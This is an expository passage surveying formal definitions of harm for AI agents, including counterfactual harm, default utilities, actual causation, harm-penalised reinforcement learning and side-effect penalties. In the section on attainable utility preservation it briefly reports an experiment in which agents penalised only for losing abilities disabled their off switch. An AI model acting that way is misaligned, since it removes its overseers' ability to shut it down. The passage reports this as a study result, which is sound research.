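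A simplified version of the proof uses two drugs that each save 80 percent of patients. In one world, drug A kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, and drug B kills only patients who would have recovered. In a second world, the drugs swap roles. All the survival rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. If it ranks one drug higher, that drug is the harmful one in one of the worlds. If it ranks them equally, it permits the harmful choice in both.

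Maximising harm-penalised utility with λ above 0 is never strictly harmful in any environment. But the agent has to know which of the two worlds it is in, and it can't work that out from survival rates. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to avoid harm reliably, but not where the agent would get it. It also proves that a bad shift exists without estimating how likely one is.

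### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose and allows the response to vary between patients. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default action is to give no drug.

The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a little extra improvement comes with a lot of extra harm. Accepting 0.2 percent less than the maximum improvement halves the expected harm, and accepting 2 percent less cuts it by 90 percent.

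These percentages are large partly because the harm is so small. With the parameters listed in the paper, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. That is why λ has to be so high to move the dose by 2 mg. The experiment demonstrates that the method runs on a realistic model, but it is weak evidence that current doses do much harm.

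In the same model, variance increases with the dose, so a risk-averse objective also picks lower and less harmful doses. Richens and colleagues then introduced a harmful shift by changing the model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and higher doses reduce the variation. The risk-averse agent then chooses a dose with more expected harm and less expected improvement than an agent that simply maximises utility.

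### The tuberculosis cycle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that counterfactual harm can rank options in a circle. Their hypothetical example has six possible outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis
3. multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis
4. latent tuberculosis
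5. a full cure with side effects
6. a full cure without side effects

If each outcome's utility is its position in the list, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5:

| Option | Outcomes | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis | (1 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive resistance, 1/2 recover with side effects | (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 |
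| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple resistance, 1/6 recover without side effects | (5 × 3 + 6) / 6 = 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud count a patient as harmed if the new option leaves them worse off than the current standard of care would. Their rule is to switch to the new option if it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Since nobody can observe the same patient under both options, they calculate the smallest and largest shares of patients harmed and helped that are consistent with the outcome probabilities.

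*Strong antibiotics against no treatment.* Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, who are better off than without treatment. The other half develop extensive resistance, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death. Patients in this second half who would have died untreated, between 0 and 1/6 of all patients, therefore benefit too. In total, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm between 1/3 and 1/2, so the doctor switches.

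*Weak antibiotics against strong.* Half of patients would develop extensive resistance on strong antibiotics, and all of them would do better on weak ones. Up to another sixth would be cured either way but would avoid the side effects by taking weak ones. The bounds are the same as before, and the doctor switches again.

Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm everyone who goes from latent tuberculosis to multiple resistance. This group makes up between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. The doctor has switched options twice, and neither switch did more harm than good, yet the final option harms most patients compared with no treatment.

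Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. Applying it requires only the average utility of each option, and a ranking by average utility can't contain a cycle. In the example, no option is harmful compared with any other.

This definition relies heavily on the utility function. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Interventionist harm also drops the distinction Richens and colleagues set out to capture, between a treatment that kills some people who would have lived and one that doesn't. Both treatments for the deadly disease raise survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so neither is harmful in this sense. Sawant and Stensrud reply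 that a doctor can't know in advance which patients a drug will harm, and that such risks should be balanced in the utility function. Whether this reply is enough depends on whether it matters who dies and why, or only how many people die.

### What happens with a fixed default

The cycle arises because the baseline changes halfway through. The doctor first measures harm against no treatment, then against strong antibiotics. If the default stays fixed, every option has a single harm score, and single scores can't form a cycle. The bounds of Sawant and Stensrud give the share of patients each option harms under each possible default:

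| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: strong antibiotics | Default: weak antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 0 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 to 1/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 |

Each column gives a consistent ranking, but the three rankings are all different, and each puts its own default first.

The cycle also depends on counting harmed patients regardless of how badly off they end up, which Sawant and Stensrud call a drawback of the measure. Weighting harm by its size, as Richens and colleagues do, removes the cycle even when the baseline moves. An agent with their penalty leaves the current default only for an option with higher expected utility, because the default has no penalty and the alternative may have one. Expected utility therefore rises with every switch, so the agent can never return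 to the option it started with. In the tuberculosis example, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so a harm-averse agent keeps whichever one it already has.

The objection shows how much the formula of Richens and colleagues favours the default, though it doesn't refute the formula. The same thing happens with the two treatments for the deadly disease. If treatment 2 is already standard practice and serves as the default, its expected harm is 0. Treatment 1 then harms everyone who dies under it but would have survived treatment 2. If the causes of failure are independent, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of patients. A harm-averse agent would therefore stick with treatment 2, even though doctors are supposed to avoid it.

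Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard "was this harmful?" as an incomplete question, like asking whether a drug is effective without saying what it is compared with. Suppose a patient dies untreated. For a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the harm is 0.6, because the treatment would have saved the patient with that probability. For a passing bystander, whose default is to do nothing, the harm is 0. Both answers are sensible, but they depend on a prior judgment about who had a duty to act.

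Alastair Norcross goes further and concludes that no act really harms anyone, and that talk of harm makes sense only relative to a context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against this view. Daniel Immerman proposes doing nothing at all as the default in every case. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this fails when an agent performs several actions at once. Whoever sets the default for an artificial agent therefore decides much of what the agent will count as harm, and should have to justify the default as carefully as the utility function.

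### Why trial data only give bounds

Survival rates from a trial leave counterfactual harm open, as the treatment example showed, but they do limit it. For a treatment and a default with two possible outcomes, the data imply that

P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{ P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0) },

where Y₀ is survival without treatment and Y₁ is survival with it. For both treatments in the example, the upper bound is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2, and the lower bound is 0.

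Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a good causal model could use the upper bound in the penalty. This is cautious, since the agent will never accept more harm for a given benefit than its λ allows. But the two treatments have the same upper bound, so the agent is indifferent between them, as is the expected-utility maximiser that the definition was meant to improve on.

Researchers can narrow the bounds with tests that predict how patients would fare, or with added assumptions. If a blood test could identify the patients who would recover untreated, doctors could see that treatment 2 kills 20 percent of them. They make up half of all patients, so the harm would be exactly 0.1. Real tests predict less well, and Sawant and Stensrud expect them to help less when outcomes are more varied than life and death. Researchers can also assume, though they can't test it, that a treatment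 never makes anyone worse off, or that patients who do well under one option tend to do well under the other.

Such assumptions are easy to overlook. In the aripiprazole model, part of the variation between patients is random noise. The calculation gives each patient the same noise at every dose, so the noise cancels out of the harm. If each dose came with fresh noise, the average improvement would be the same but the expected harm would be larger. In a simulated environment, by contrast, a programmer can observe the counterfactual directly by rerunning the same episode with the same random numbers and the default action.

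Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about whether a person would otherwise have been better off. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022), Peet and Pitcovski argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves it indeterminate whether any given event was terribly harmful or highly beneficial. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh similarly argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. This problem does not arise in the causal models of Richens and colleagues, because hidden variables fix what would happen to each person under every action. An engineer may accept this as a modelling choice, but it is a substantive assumption about the world.

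### Sequences of decisions

Most artificial agents make many decisions in a row. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the penalty to this setting. At each step t, their agent is in a state x and compares its action a with a reference action a′. The harm rate is the probability that a gives a worse immediate outcome than a′ for the individual concerned:

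HR(x; a, a′) = P( Yₜ(a) < Yₜ(a′) | Xₜ = x ).

The agent maximises the discounted sum of Yₜ − β × HR over time, where β plays the same role as λ. The reference can be a fixed action or an existing policy, such as how doctors currently treat patients. The main method counts how often harm occurs, so a trivial loss adds as much to the penalty as a serious one, but a supplement gives a version that weights harm by its size.

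A small example with four patients and two rounds of treatment shows the trade-off between total outcome and harm. Surgery in both rounds gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to 1/4.

Since the data can't reveal how one patient's outcomes under two actions are related, Li and colleagues assume a correlation, ρ. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is

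HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ),

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under a, r′ and σ′ are those under a′, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose action a is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then 24 percent at ρ = 0, 16 percent at ρ = 0.5 and about 1 percent at ρ = 0.9. All three values fit the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of them.

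The algorithm first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and subtracts the penalty from the recorded outcome. It then runs a standard reinforcement learning method on the adjusted data. Li and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, the learned policy comes close to the best achievable balance of outcome and harm as the data grow and the harm estimates improve. The guarantee assumes the chosen ρ is correct.

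They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. A policy trained to ignore harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8 percent. With β = 7, the harm rate fell to between 6.5 and 7.7 percent, depending on ρ, and the outcome fell by 16 to 19 percent, to between 4.90 and 5.10. The policy in the original records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3 percent. However, the harm rates reported for the comparison policies are identical at every ρ, although the formula makes them depend on ρ. The test therefore seems to have varied ρ only in training, not in scoring, which makes it a weaker check than it appears.

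The method also measures harm one step at a time, starting from the patient's current state. Suppose a drug gives every patient a slightly better month than the reference drug, but breeds resistance that makes both drugs useless afterwards. Its harm rate in the first month is zero. From the second month on, the patient is already resistant, so the reference drug would fail too. The bad months still lower the total outcome, but the method never adds a harm penalty to the first prescription for causing them.

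## Harm as causing an outcome below a default level

Suppose Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The philosopher Ben Bradley used this case to illustrate preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced a moment later.

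The other serious problem Bradley raises is distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. *Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) recounts that Bradley listed seven requirements for a theory of harm, including that it fit the data. Bradley thought the leading account failed badly and saw no popular alternative, and so proposed replacing harm with better-behaved notions.

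Beckers and colleagues think the notion of harm can be saved with a better definition of causation, which deals with preemption, and a default utility, which deals with failures to benefit. In their example of preemption, a military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps, without knowing which holds refugees and which holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. It bombs the refugees, who would have died anyway, but it seems absurd to say the drone didn't harm them.

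### Actual causation

The simplest test for causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. Batman's heart attack fails this test because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more permissive test, which changes the event while holding some other facts as they actually were.

Beckers and colleagues use a version that compares two events and two outcomes. Let X = x be what happened, X = x′ an alternative, φ the actual result and φ′ a result incompatible with it. The symbol ⊨ means "it is true in this model, given the background facts". Then X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of φ rather than φ′ if:

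- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened: ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w would produce φ′: ⊨ (W = w) and ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] φ′.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a set of variables, no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

For Batman, let H be 1 if he has a heart attack, C if the cannonball hits him, S if his heart stops, K if the cannonball kills him and D if he dies. The equations are:

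S = H
K = C and not S
D = S or K

All the variables are 1 except K, which is 0 because Batman was already dead when the cannonball hit him. Without the heart attack, S would be 0, K would be 1 and Batman would still die. But AC2 allows holding K at its actual value of 0. With H = 0 and K = 0, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

This works only if the model includes S and K. In a cruder model where D = H or C, the only other fact to hold fixed is that the cannonball hit Batman, and he then dies with or without the heart attack. The modeller has to know that the order of events matters and include that order in the model.

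### The conditions for harm

Let o be the actual outcome, U the person's utility function and d the default utility. X = x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- **H1.** The outcome is below the default: U(o) < d.
- **H2.** X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′, with U(o) < U(o′).

It *strictly* harms the person if, in addition:

- **H3.** The alternative would not really have been worse: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is what x′ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

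If Batman's default is to be alive, his heart attack meets all three conditions. H3 holds because he would have died even without the heart attack.

The golf clubs example meets H2, since Batman's decision caused Robin to go without them. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, his utility isn't below the default, so H1 fails and Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, a default that includes the clubs seems reasonable, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

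The case of a customer who leaves no tip has the same causal structure. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at receiving one and conclude that the customer harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip and there is no harm. The equations and utilities can be identical in both places, with only the default d differing.

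The definition needs the better alternative in H2, because a simpler definition that counted anything causing an outcome below the default as harm would include too much. Suppose Barney has a painful disease and takes pill A but not pill B, wrongly believing that pill A alone will cure him completely. Pill A alone cures him partially, both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. Taking pill A caused an outcome below the default of full health, but the alternative was worse, so taking it does not satisfy H2 and is not harm. Skipping pill B does satisfy the conditions for harm, which seems right.

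### The car and the fence

The result is less obvious for the autonomous car that steers into a safety fence. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car ahead. In the manufacturer's model, the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing, because Bob can't take over in time.

Steering into the fence prevented the worse collision, much as the heart attack prevented death by cannonball. AC2 therefore allows the modeller to hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. If the car had done nothing and that fact had stayed the same, Bob would have been unhurt. With a default of 1, H1 and H2 hold, so the car harmed Bob. But if the car had done nothing and that fact had not been held fixed, his utility would have been 0, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict.

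Bob has a different model. He says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle. This adds a third option:

| Alternative to hitting the fence | Bob's utility with "no collision" held fixed | Bob's utility with nothing held fixed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert Bob, if he is right about his driving | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |

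The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options existed, and that they could agree on the default and every utility without resolving this. It doesn't settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to. Unless someone else decides which options a car ought to have, the definition also gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to build cars with fewer options, because that leaves fewer alternatives against which anyone can find strict harm.

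The list of options also matters when Veronica accidentally breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, the rescue did no harm. If Veronica could have rescued her without breaking the arm, the broken arm is a harm when the default is rescue without injury, but not when the default is drowning.

### How much harm

Engineers often need to compare harmful options, so *Quantifying Harm* turns the yes-or-no definition into a number. If X = x rather than X = x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

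max{ 0, min( d, U(o′) ) − U(o) }.

The harm of X = x is the largest such number over all alternatives and all outcomes they could have caused in the sense of AC2.

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default utility is 0.2, which corresponds to the customary $20 tip. Alice has only $5 in cash and can't get more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she leaves $5, the harm is zero, even though the waiter's utility is still below the default. If she had $30, giving all of it would maximise the waiter's utility, but any tip of at least $20 would do no harm. An agent that minimises harm can therefore stop once everybody has reached the default, whereas one that maximises utility has to keep giving.

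The default can also be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally spend $15 to $20 on a present, a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither.

### Adding probability

The natural way to deal with uncertainty is to minimise expected harm. Suppose a patient can either take a medicine that keeps them stable (utility 0.5) or have surgery that kills them with probability p and otherwise cures them (utility 1). If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.5(1 − p) for the medicine and 0.5p for surgery. The paper gives 0.5 and p, apparently by comparing each outcome directly with the default. Either way, surgery is less harmful when p is small.

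Now suppose the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5. The medicine then does no harm, while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5p. The paper presents this as capturing the idea that one shouldn't gamble when a good enough outcome is certain. But an agent that only minimised expected harm would refuse the surgery even if the risk of death were one in a billion, because improvements above the default do not offset harm.

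Expected harm can also conflict with people's choices. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves that risk. A safe trip has a utility of 1 at the speed limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, and a fatal trip has a utility of −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. Most people still want the faster car, even after hearing the figures.

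*Quantifying Harm* accounts for this with a weighting function w, borrowed from research on how people judge risk:

weighted expected harm = Σ w( P(k) ) × harm in situation k.

If the weighting function w gives zero weight to a probability of one in two million, the weighted harm is zero at full speed but still 0.1 at the slower speed. Other weightings exaggerate small risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans exaggerated the risk of flying and drove instead, which led to more deaths.

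This is plausible as a description of people but risky as a specification. A manufacturer using a weighting that ignores fatal accidents would choose the speed that kills twice as many people. The formula's result also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities. If the modeller splits a 10 percent risk into 200,000 situations, each with a probability of one in two million, the weighted harm vanishes. The paper leaves policymakers to decide how far their weights should follow people's habits.

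### Adding up many people

For a group, the simplest rule is to sum the harm to each person. *Quantifying Harm* argues that even this rule avoids a well-known problem with maximising total utility, which can favour killing a healthy person to save five patients who each need a different organ. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, the paper argues, taking the organs harms the healthy person, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

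That conclusion depends on a particular reading of "current state of health". The patients die without transplants. If their default is being alive, their deaths fall below it, and the decision not to operate caused those deaths rather than five recoveries. H1 and H2 then hold for every patient, and killing Billy gives the smaller total harm. To prohibit killing him, the modeller has to set the patients' default at dying of their illness, so the prohibition comes from that choice rather than from summing harms.

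Adding up harms also leaves out who suffers them. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. People judge the policy very differently if those 1,000 all belong to one poor minority than if they were effectively chosen at random. The paper has the modeller list groups in advance and adds a penalty, α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. In this example, the population's average is 0.01. If the victims make up an entire listed group, that group's average is 1, so the penalty applies for any β below 0.99. A listed group whose members face the same 1 percent risk as everyone else doesn't trigger it.

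The list can include every set of up to five people, which would protect single victims such as Billy. A large α then makes any policy that singles nobody out preferable to one that does. But α is a fixed penalty applied only once, so if a policy already singles out one group, singling out a second adds only the harm itself. If every available policy singles someone out, they all receive the same penalty and only the sum matters.

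Weighting probabilities helps with a puzzle from Alastair Norcross, a philosopher who doubts that any act really harms anyone. People tend to make a circle of judgments: one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, the headaches are worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, and those risks are worse than the one death. *Quantifying Harm* points out that Norcross describes the risks in two ways. When people compare them with headaches, the risk comes from driving to buy painkillers, which feels negligible. When people compare them with one death, it comes from poisonous gas, which feels frightening. If people weight the same probability differently in the two stories, their judgments aren't circular. This explains the judgments but doesn't justify them, because the expected number of deaths is about five in both stories.

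### Default utility or default action

Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default utility, while Richens and colleagues use a default action. The two groups have criticised each other's definitions at length, mostly by discussing particular cases.

Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Their definition compares the outcome with a default utility, and the reaction leaves the patient below it, whatever the guidelines recommended. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone who asks about this drug's harm usually wants a comparison with no treatment. With no treatment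 as the default, they find harm too. Beckers and colleagues object that a default has little purpose if anyone can replace it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Theft is a problem for the default-based definition. Suppose Bob has a dollar, Alice steals it, and his colleague Eve gives him another out of pity. If Bob's default is to have one dollar, he doesn't end up below it, so H1 fails and Alice didn't harm him under this definition. For the theft to count as a harm of one dollar under the formula, the default would have to be at least two dollars, which is more than Bob had to begin with. Richens and colleagues insist that stealing harms the victim whether or not someone makes up the loss.

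Beckers and colleagues reply that this confuses harm with blame. They want a morally neutral concept of harm that applies to forest fires as well as thieves. Their definition also still counts the theft as harmful to Eve if her default is to keep her money, because it left her a dollar poorer. But an agent that considered only Bob's interests would have no reason not to rob him if it expected a generous colleague to replace the money.

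The groups also disagree about a version of the golf clubs example in which Eve is planning to rob Robin but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Batman, who doesn't know about her plan, keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. Eve harmed Robin, so Robin's default utility must be higher than his utility when robbed. But then Batman's decision also meets H1 and H2, since Eve wouldn't have robbed Robin if he'd had the clubs. Richens and colleagues think the definition again mistakes a failure to benefit for harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin but deny that he deserves blame.

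The disagreement arises because a default utility is set for the victim, while a default action is set for the agent. A default utility applies the same standard to everyone whose conduct contributed to the robbery. With default actions, the modeller can hold Eve to "don't rob people" and Batman to "keep your own clubs". The difference is large for an artificial agent that must avoid causing harm, because H2 considers every alternative the agent had. Under a default utility, the agent therefore causes harm whenever it could have prevented someone from falling below the default and didn't. This brings back much of Asimov's inaction clause, along with its problems.

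Comparing every alternative also changes the results for both treatments of the disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients before the disease can, so it counts as the cause of all of those deaths. Under treatment 1, 20 percent of patients also die. If the two treatments work independently, 80 percent of those patients would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of all patients. Richens and colleagues' formula gave 10 percent for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1.

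Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful, since it never does worse than a placebo. The 16 percent also depends on which other treatments exist. It would be zero without treatment 2, and 20 percent if someone invented a perfect cure. *Quantifying Harm* replies that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, and so would look better than one that used treatment 2. That is a fair criticism of an agent that only minimises harm, but the agent of Richens and colleagues also counts utility, so it withholds treatment 2 only if its harm aversion is high.

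### Causal paths and facts held fixed

Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm to handle preemption. The modeller replaces the agent's action with the default but lets the change spread only along chosen causal paths. Along the other paths, everything responds to the agent's actual action. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have. If the default is that Alice doesn't steal, Eve steals the clubs instead, so Bob loses them either way. If the modeller blocks the path from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve still doesn't steal under the default, Bob keeps his clubs, and Alice's theft counts as harmful.

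The modeller has to decide when to block a path, because the causal model doesn't always determine this. In one case, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same causal model describes both cases, with a utility for Bob of 2 if neither Alice nor Eve acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. Richens and colleagues want the theft to count as harm and the shooting not to. They therefore block the path through Eve for the theft, which gives a harm of 2 − 1 = 1, and leave it open for the shooting, which gives a harm of zero.

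Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result. With a default of 2, their own definition classifies both cases as harm but not strict harm, and leaves any moral difference to a theory of blame. Richens and colleagues regard direct and total harm as different quantities, and compare choosing between them to medical researchers' choice of which treatment effects to measure. But a researcher can report both quantities, while an agent deciding whether to shoot needs to know which one to act on.

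AC2 avoids this choice by allowing any combination of actual facts to stay fixed, but this creates another problem. Suppose a soldier is drowning. If his officer swims out to rescue him, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, another will. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's decision therefore counts as causing the death and harming the soldier, who would have died either way. H3 doesn't prevent this result because it excludes only alternatives that would have been worse, and here the alternative was equally bad. H3 can't simply be made stricter, because Batman's heart attack would then no longer count as a strict harm.

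Beckers and colleagues concede that the problem of actual causation isn't fully solved. They describe an officer who commands two soldiers, one of them a spy who does the opposite of what he is told, so one of them shoots the victim whatever the officer orders. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he ordered the soldiers to fire, and much less right if he ordered them not to, though the two cases have the same structure. A common remedy is to make the theory of causation depend partly on norms about what people ought to do, but that would weaken the claim that harm is morally neutral.

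Searching through all the facts that might stay fixed is also slow, and in the worst case the time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Quantifying Harm* predicts that most practical models will be small, but the drug-dose model of Richens and colleagues has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which rules out checking them one by one.

### Whether this defines harm

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and call this flexibility a feature. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by performing euthanasia, they can describe this as a disagreement about the default d. H1 to H3 therefore determine whether an event causes harm only once someone has specified a causal model, a utility function and a default.

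The conditions still make progress on preemption, where they give a definite answer that no reasonable default would change. On failures to benefit, they mostly move the problem into the choice of the default d, because the modeller must already know that Robin isn't entitled to golf clubs and that an American waiter more or less is entitled to a tip. Some disputes aren't about the default. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about the options, and the case of the drowning soldier raises a question about causation. Bradley might even claim to be partly right, since causation, utility and a default are separate, better-behaved notions, and an engineer could use all three without calling the result harm.

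Philosophers still disagree about these problems. Justin Klocksiem, who defends the counterfactual account, has proposed that a failure to benefit can involve harm without the agent *doing* harm. This is close to the distinction Beckers and colleagues draw between harm and blame. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this proposal in *Doing Harm* (2023). They also argue that, on the counterfactual account, a harmful act can leave someone much better off than a beneficial one would, as with the two dartboards. Neil Feit replied in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) by appealing to plural harm, in which several events together harm someone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reject that reply.

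*What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account of harm with a historical baseline. If that baseline is how well off the person was beforehand, the modeller can no longer choose the default level d. Robin had no golf clubs beforehand, so Batman didn't harm him by keeping his own. But the American waiter didn't have the tip beforehand either, so a customer who leaves nothing would do no harm. An engineer who disagreed would have to appeal to custom again to set the default.

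## Harm as reducing what others can do

A default utility only works once somebody has decided what a waiter or a caddy is entitled to. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, try to avoid that decision by penalising the agent for reducing what someone can achieve later. A cleaning robot would then be penalised for breaking a vase even if nobody had told it that vases matter, because breaking the vase rules out every later task that needs it, such as putting flowers in it.

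### Penalties for the agent's own lost options

The early versions measured the loss by the agent's own abilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d(s; b) from the task reward. Here s is the state the agent has reached, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their own measure, relative reachability, is

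d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max{ 0, R(b; y) − R(s; y) },

where the sum runs over all N possible states y. R(x; y) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from x to y.

An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In one test, a robot must push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushes, it can't restore the starting state, but a box pushed into the corner is stuck permanently. Under the older penalty, the robot takes the shortest route and pushes the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushes the box sideways because that leaves more states reachable.

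Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, replaces the states y with a set of M reward functions, often random ones:

d(s; b) = (1/M) Σ | V_r(b) − V_r(s) |.

V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. In a test with an off switch, where the baseline was the agent doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But the same penalty discourages improvements people would welcome. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three further limits: the method requires solving every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and guarantees nothing about how often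 the agent will cause harm.

Both formulas describe what the agent itself could still do. They protect other people only to the extent that people need the same things as the agent and have the same abilities.

### Counting other people's futures

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) measures the loss to others directly. In its basic setting, a robot works alone until it finishes, and then other agents use the same environment, following fixed policies. Each of these agents has a value function V, where V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The robot is uncertain about these functions, so it assigns a probability P(V) to each one in a finite set. The set can represent several people, or several guesses about one person.

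On every step the robot receives α₁r₁, where r₁ is its ordinary task reward. On the last step, which ends in state s, it also receives

γ α₂ F(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". At α₂ = 0 the robot ignores everyone else, and at α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

F combines the others' prospects. The paper illustrates three versions of F with a doll that each agent wants to play with, and that the robot has to leave somewhere for whoever comes next.

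- **Expected return:** F(s) = Σ P(V) V(s). The robot leaves the doll close to most of the others.
- **Worst case:** F(s) is the lowest V(s) that has a probability above zero. The robot minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away.
- **Losses only:** F(s) = Σ P(V) min{ V(s), V(s₀) }, where s₀ is the starting state. The robot leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the agents worse off.

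The losses-only version is the closest to a definition of harm, since the robot gains nothing by improving on the starting state. But if a single V adds up several people's rewards, the robot can harm one of them and offset the loss by helping another.

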